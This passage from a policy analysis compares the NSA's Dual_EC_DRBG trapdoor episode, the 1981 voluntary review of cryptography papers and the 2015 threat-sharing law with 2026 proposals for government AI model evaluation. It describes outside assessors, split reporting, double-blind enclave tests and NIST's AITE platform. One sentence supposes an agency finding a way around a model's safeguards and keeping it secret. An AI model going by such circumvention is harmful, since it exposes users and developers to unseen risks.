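The fullest account of how the generator became a standard is *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the agency's main outside advisory board. It includes minutes of meetings with NIST staff and separate assessments by outside experts. In one assessment, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten described two warnings that should each have led NIST to drop the generator.

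In 2005 researchers noticed that whoever chose P and Q could have built in a trapdoor, and NIST learned of this the same year. In 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased. Withholding more bits would have fixed the bias and also made a trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. Felten thought the NSA might have objected because of the trapdoor.

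NIST let users generate their own constants but required them to show that they had done so randomly. It never asked the NSA to show the same for the original constants, which NIST recommended and required in products it certified. Staff explained in 2014 that the Defense Department was already using the generator and that they had thought a trapdoor unlikely. One of them admitted that they should have asked whether a standard could include an algorithm that *might* have one.

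The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote a column about the problem in 2007, but the standard did not change for six years. More than 50 certified products included the generator. RSA Security made it the default in its BSAFE software library, according to Threatpost.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. NIST advised the public to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment (Kelsey, 2015). It later removed the generator from the standard. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. This is an inference, since nobody outside the agency has produced the secret value d, but the evidence for it is strong.

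### The 2014 review and what it means for AI testing

NIST's director asked for an outside review in February 2014. The seven experts included Felten, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method. Rivest thought that the harm to users might have been small but that the harm to NIST's credibility was "considerable". He also thought the other standards NIST had developed with the NSA now needed critical review. Suspicion extended to standards with no known flaw, including a set of elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for digital signatures. NIST could not tell the panel how many candidates the NSA had tried before choosing those curves.

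The advisory board concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. It recommended hiring more cryptographers, involving academics more and holding open competitions. NIST accepted in a statement that it needed more in-house expertise. It also published the briefing papers it had written for the panel, said it would credit the NSA's contributions by name, and reported to the board on its reforms the following February (NIST, 2015). NIST remained legally required to consult the NSA, a requirement that Congressman Alan Grayson had proposed to abolish.

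The NSA's record on cryptographic standards is mixed. Felten credited the agency with strengthening two earlier standards, the DES encryption method and the SHA algorithm. He also noted that it had pushed for a shorter DES key, which weakened the method, and that he knew of no technical justification for the change. NIST needed enough experts of its own to tell good advice from bad.

The case also counts against a simple argument for civilian control, because NIST, a civilian agency, had the final say on its own standard and deferred anyway. As CAISI's parent body, it is in a weaker position now, because the NSA-led process only has to consult it. If lack of expertise was the problem, CAISI's budget matters at least as much as which agency houses it.

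The precedent matters most for the NSA's AI benchmark because the benchmark is classified. Because outsiders could examine the generator's design, they found the possible trapdoor a year before NIST published the standard. NIST went ahead despite their warnings, but cryptographers could avoid the generator, and everyone knew where to look in 2013. If the classified benchmark left out a kind of attack that the NSA itself relies on, no outside scientist could notice the gap.

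The harm would be different, though. A hidden weakness in a cryptographic standard exposes the customers of companies that build the standard into their products, while a bad benchmark misleads officials but doesn't change the model. The nearest equivalent would be an agency finding a way around a model's safeguards and keeping it for its own use instead of telling the developer. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this, but it has the same mixed motives that Felten described, since it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones.

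A NIST standard succeeds only if thousands of engineers around the world trust it enough to use it, whereas government access to the leading closed American models depends on a handful of companies, at least some of which already deal with the NSA. Distrust among academics would therefore hinder the checking of results more than it would reduce access. Distrust among customers could threaten access too, because a developer that sells abroad might worry that foreign buyers would suspect any model the NSA had examined before release, as cryptographers came to suspect NIST's elliptic curves.

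### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA had clashed with academic cryptographers long before Dual_EC_DRBG. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, traces the dispute to 1977. That year an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that presenting certain papers at a symposium might break arms-export law. The society went ahead, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had been behind the letter. The government also used a secrecy law to bar George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, from disclosing an encryption device he had invented, but withdrew the order in 1978 after protests.

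In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals before the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science. The agency argued that publishing the results would harm national security and suggested that the applicants, Rivest and Leonard Adleman, talk to the NSA about funding instead. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared this to physicists losing their freedom from government controls at Los Alamos.

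The foundation funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to let the foundation review any results that might need classifying, and to withhold them for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, about a year after the NSA's objection. The work was delayed, but it continued because a civilian funder could refuse the agency.

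The Public Cryptography Study Group, which a universities' association formed in 1980, tried to settle the wider dispute. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none of them had sought security clearance and they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They proposed a voluntary trial instead:

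1. The NSA invites authors to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to journals.
2. It returns each paper promptly, explaining "to the extent feasible" any changes or delays it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, of whom the president's science adviser picks three and the NSA's director two.
4. Authors and publishers remain free to ignore the result.

Davida alone dissented. He feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one.

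By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. Both cases ended in agreement. He counted papers, not authors, so the number of academics who complied is unknown. But the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. If the trial had run for 12 to 18 months, roughly a third or more of the field's papers went through it. That is a high rate for a scheme with no penalties, and it weakens the claim that academics will not cooperate with an intelligence agency, though MIT's existing habit may account for some of that rate.

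The agreement did not stop cryptography from growing into a large public science. By the late 1990s NIST could choose the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open process that Cerf later held up as a model, and public research exposed the flaws in Dual_EC_DRBG. Congress never made the review compulsory, so Davida's main fear did not come true. But the NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field. Commercial demand for encryption was already drawing them in, and it probably shaped the field more than the review did.

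Frontier AI resembles the cryptography of 1981 in one respect, which is that a few organisations do the work that worries the agency. But the cryptographers wanted to publish, and their manuscripts contained everything the NSA needed to see. AI developers treat their models as commercial secrets, and evaluators would learn almost nothing from manuscripts because they need to run the models. Manuscript review also couldn't cover AI research in general, given that O'Donovan and colleagues found almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers to invite to their survey.

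This kind of review could work for the testers' own reports. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, close to the number of papers the NSA handled in the trial. Many more than 4% of the reports would probably contain something sensitive, since CAISI looks for dangerous abilities on purpose, and developers would also need to protect their secrets. The main difference is that in 1981 an author could publish unless the NSA persuaded him not to, whereas in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its reports, with no published procedure for appeal.

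### The 2015 law on sharing threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried to encourage companies to share signs of cyber-attacks with the government and each other. It protects them from liability for doing so, including under antitrust law. Recipients include the NSA, as ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* notes, but the main channel is civilian. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. An *indicator* is a technical clue to an attack, such as a pattern of suspicious traffic, which other organisations' computers can use to spot the same attacker.

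The department's inspector general has tracked the service. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Participants | Of which outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 |
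| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the legal protection stayed in force. The protection therefore can't explain the fall, though it may have helped companies to join in the first place. The DHS inspector general mostly blamed the agency, CISA, for failing to recruit and keep participants. An earlier report from the same office (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the shared information. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, by Congress's auditor, GAO, credits the law with leading to automated tools that outside organisations had lacked.

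The recovery in 2024 depended almost entirely on one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been about 2 million. The collapse in 2022 happened because one federal agency stopped contributing. According to The Record, the agency left because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data into the system. This gives some support to the argument that contributors want a host with better security, although this contributor was part of the government.

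The inspector general's auditors approached 135 participants about the service. Ten responded, and they found it useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, which is more than CAISI's entire budget.

In cyber-threat sharing, as in AI testing, the government wants companies to volunteer something that could get them into trouble. Legal protection makes sharing less risky for a developer but adds no benefits, and the record suggests that companies gradually stop participating if the benefits are small. A developer that receives useful test results has a better reason to stay than a company that gets a feed of threat indicators it could buy elsewhere.

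The differences are larger. A company that shares a threat indicator provides information about someone else's attack, whereas a developer that shares an unreleased model exposes its own product. Protection from lawsuits would not compensate the developer for a theft, or for an export restriction imposed after officials saw what the model could do. There are also far fewer developers. The sharing service had 135 participants in 2022 and still lost nearly all its indicators when one large contributor left. CAISI's agreements cover only five companies, and if OpenAI withdrew, the NSA-led process might have nothing to test.

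The law would fit AI better for sharing information about attacks on models, or about flaws that models find. The Treasury has a clearinghouse for AI-discovered vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle, and industry groups say the administration has made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat data, thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs but would benefit from an update on distillation attacks.

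The law has depended on short extensions since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice, and the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that both parties support a long-term renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend the law to 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not passed its own version. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that at the end of November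 Congress had still not agreed on the government funding measure that would probably carry another short extension.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority expired, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. The lapses were short and his members were already committed, so this is weak evidence that companies would share without protection. The politics are better evidence on whether a security purpose makes a programme durable. Few causes have a clearer security purpose than defence against hackers, yet one senator's complaint about censorship has kept this law on extensions of a few months at a time.

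## Designs meant to keep security access without losing publication and breadth

Under a 1981 compromise with cryptographers, the NSA saw papers before publication and the authors kept the right to publish them. Several proposals and experiments from 2026 are meant to achieve something similar in AI testing. If they work, security agencies could get deep access to models without the secrecy and narrow agenda that critics expect to come with it.

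### Outside assessors for the classified benchmark

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so no expert outside the process could catch a mistake.

Liu would keep the classified process and amend it:

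1. The Defense Department designates some federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Contractors run these centres for the government. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
2. The assessors check the evaluations, and federal agencies with security clearance still make the final decision. The government approves cloud-computing services in a similar way, through a programme called FedRAMP.
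3. NIST consults the heads of the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency, then publishes criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get covered models early.

The centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. But the same agreements tie them to those sponsors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes the centres as "dependent on federal support" and notes that each must have a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. Liu counts their existing work with the benchmarking agencies as a qualification, but a critic could call it a conflict of interest. A centre that reported a gap in the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of the department that funds it.

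The centre might still report the gap, and a classified objection is better than none. But outsiders would not know that it had objected or whether the NSA had listened. A different sponsor would help with the first problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor the same kind of centre, which could compete with industry for staff. Twelve federal agencies already sponsor such centres. The Commerce centre would need cleared staff and secure facilities before it could check the benchmark, whereas Liu's candidates already have them.

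Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Time may be harder to find than money. David Sacks called the cut to 30 days of early government access a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that these were calendar days. That leaves about 22 working days, so a check lasting one working week would use nearly a quarter of them.

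Most of that burden would disappear if the centres checked the benchmark once instead of each model's evaluation. Liu's proposal allows either approach. A single check could catch flaws in the benchmark's design, but not mistakes the agencies made in running it.

The trusted-partner criteria could do more to widen access than the assessors. The order describes these partners mainly as a way to protect critical infrastructure, so power companies and banks are more likely to qualify than a university group that studies alignment. NIST could write the criteria to include safety researchers, but a group that met the criteria could not use the order to sue if officials turned it down.

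### A public summary with a classified annex

In split reporting, evaluators put the dangerous details in a classified annex and publish the rest, such as the types of tests, the scores and the limits of the method. Executive Order 14409 does not require this. Hickok points out that the order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress, a role for Congress's auditor, or a way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests.

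A summary can reveal more than intended. If the government designates a model that scores 60 on a public hacking test as covered, but not two others that score 40 and 55, readers can guess that the secret threshold corresponds to a score between 55 and 60. This seems a small loss, because an overall score does not show a foreign hacker which attacks the benchmark includes. A list of the individual attacks that a model failed to carry out would be more sensitive. UK AISI's public report on Zero Energy, which the NCSC advised on, suggests that evaluators can publish a good deal without giving instructions for an attack.

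The harder question is who decides what is hazardous. In the Federal Register, the order has a clause on sharing assessments "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd's office published a letter that interprets this as including decisions about sharing, but the sentence could refer only to which models are covered. On Budd's reading, one official would help set the standard, apply it and decide what researchers learn about the result.

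American officials have already withheld information that looks harmless. In May 2026 the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished the order, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The names of the three companies would not help anyone attack a computer network. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that August that CAISI was refusing to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Those findings are also unlikely to contain instructions for a weapon. Khanna belongs to the opposition, and the government may have had reasons in both cases that it did not give.

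A report split into a public summary and a classified annex would need rules for deciding what to withhold. The rules could make publication the default, require the reviewer to identify each dangerous passage by a deadline, and let the evaluators appeal to people outside the reviewing agency. The 1981 procedure for cryptography papers had most of these features. Developers would also want to remove trade secrets, so the report could label each cut as protecting the public or the company. Somebody with clearance, perhaps at the Government Accountability Office, would have to check that the summary was fair, because the public couldn't compare it with the annex.

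### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Developers want to protect their models' weights, and evaluators want to keep their test questions out of developers' training data, where they would inflate later scores. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to research this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data that its owners keep private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one of the reasons for confidentiality. It announces a research project and does not name a model or a developer.

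OpenMined's work with other partners has gone further. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a method that works roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a computer with a *secure enclave*, hardware that encrypts whatever it holds in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control.
2. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party compares this with the software it expects and uploads nothing unless they match.
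3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand, and shuts down.

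The parties still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude against them.

UK AISI and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial gave useful feedback but protected no real secrets. The first test to protect real secrets came in August 2026, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, questioned the model about subjects such as weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm, using prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with prompts about content harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the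 prompts or the answers.

These tests fell short of the full method in two ways. Gemini needed some of Google's proprietary functions, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the software's fingerprint. AVERI therefore had to place some trust in the company whose model it was testing.

Scale is the other difficulty. Flash-Lite is a lightweight model, and the test used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips just to store its parameters. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many connected machines, a setup they have not yet tried. The encryption should add less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review cause more delay, which is a serious drawback for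 evaluators who have only a few weeks before a release.

Isaac, Messing and Lum expect the method in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and government evaluators. So far the evaluators have only sent prompts. A serious hacking test gives a model tools and hours to attack a network, and all of that would have to run inside the enclave. Evaluators might also submit code that examines a model's internal computations, but the 2026 tests did not include this.

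If enclave testing does scale up, it will weaken one of the main arguments for security housing, because an institute could reduce the risk of a leak by never holding the weights, without moving to an intelligence agency. The NSA could also run classified questions without revealing them to the developer. Under either host, an enclave would not reassure a developer that fears what officials will do with the results.

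Foreign evaluators might gain the most from testing models without receiving the weights, because they would have a better argument that no export has taken place. But this would not have helped UK AISI in September 2026, when the obstacle was a White House request.

### A separate civilian track

A government could also keep its classified work unchanged and run a public programme beside it. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a test platform run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. Outside groups supply private datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST scores the models. Anyone who accepts the rules may apply. According to NIST's road map (2026), a public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty.

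NIST began AITE about six weeks after the reported pause in CAISI's assessments, so it could evidently still start a programme that publishes scores for named models, as long as the topics were safe. The first three tasks, described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none measures a dangerous ability.

There is no public sign that AITE receives unreleased models. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it accepts any model that works with its interface and meets the evaluation criteria. A developer could therefore submit a model before launch, but has little reason to do so because NIST will publish the score. NIST has announced no arrangement for models with reduced safeguards. AITE launched with results from one model, and its first phase will add only a "very limited number" of tests and models.

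AITE could still broaden the questions government asks. A university could offer a private dataset that tests whether models deceive their users, and if NIST accepted it, the results would be public. NIST plans to have hundreds of tasks eventually, but in the early phases it will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. That favours tests with simple scoring over the long tests alignment researchers often need.

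### Effects on the six parts of access

| Part of access | Outside assessors and partner criteria | Split reporting | Enclave tests | AITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | No change | No change | Perhaps more, if fear of theft is the obstacle | Any that owners submit; one at launch |
| When | Later, if assessors check every model | No change | Before release in principle; set-up is slow | No sign of unreleased models |
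| How deeply | No change | No change | Prompts only so far | Scores on fixed tasks |
| By whom | Adds cleared centres, perhaps other partners | No change | Adds outside and foreign evaluators | Outside groups supply the tests |
| Which questions | Still cyber only | No change | Whatever the evaluator asks within the enclave's limits | Three image tasks, with more planned |
| Right to publish | No change | Public summary, subject to review | Up to the parties | NIST publishes all scores |

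Liu's assessors would make the classified results more reliable, but the public still couldn't see them. Split reporting would let the public see more, but it wouldn't add any models or questions. Enclave tests would protect secrets on both sides, but they give evaluators no right to publish. AITE publishes everything, but about models that developers have little reason to hide.

Governments could close some of these gaps by combining the designs. CAISI could test unreleased models in enclaves, the NSA could run its classified benchmark on the same models, and both could publish summaries under one set of rules. No technical barrier prevents them from publishing these summaries, and UK AISI already publishes comparable reports. The largest models could not be included until enclaves can hold them.

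A combined scheme would still depend on developers' consent and on the White House. If the president created it by executive order, he could suspend it as easily as officials paused CAISI's reports. Congress could protect it better if the bill that would write the centre into law also required published summaries. The hazard reviewers would then need protection too, since a president who chose all of them could still keep the summaries nearly empty.
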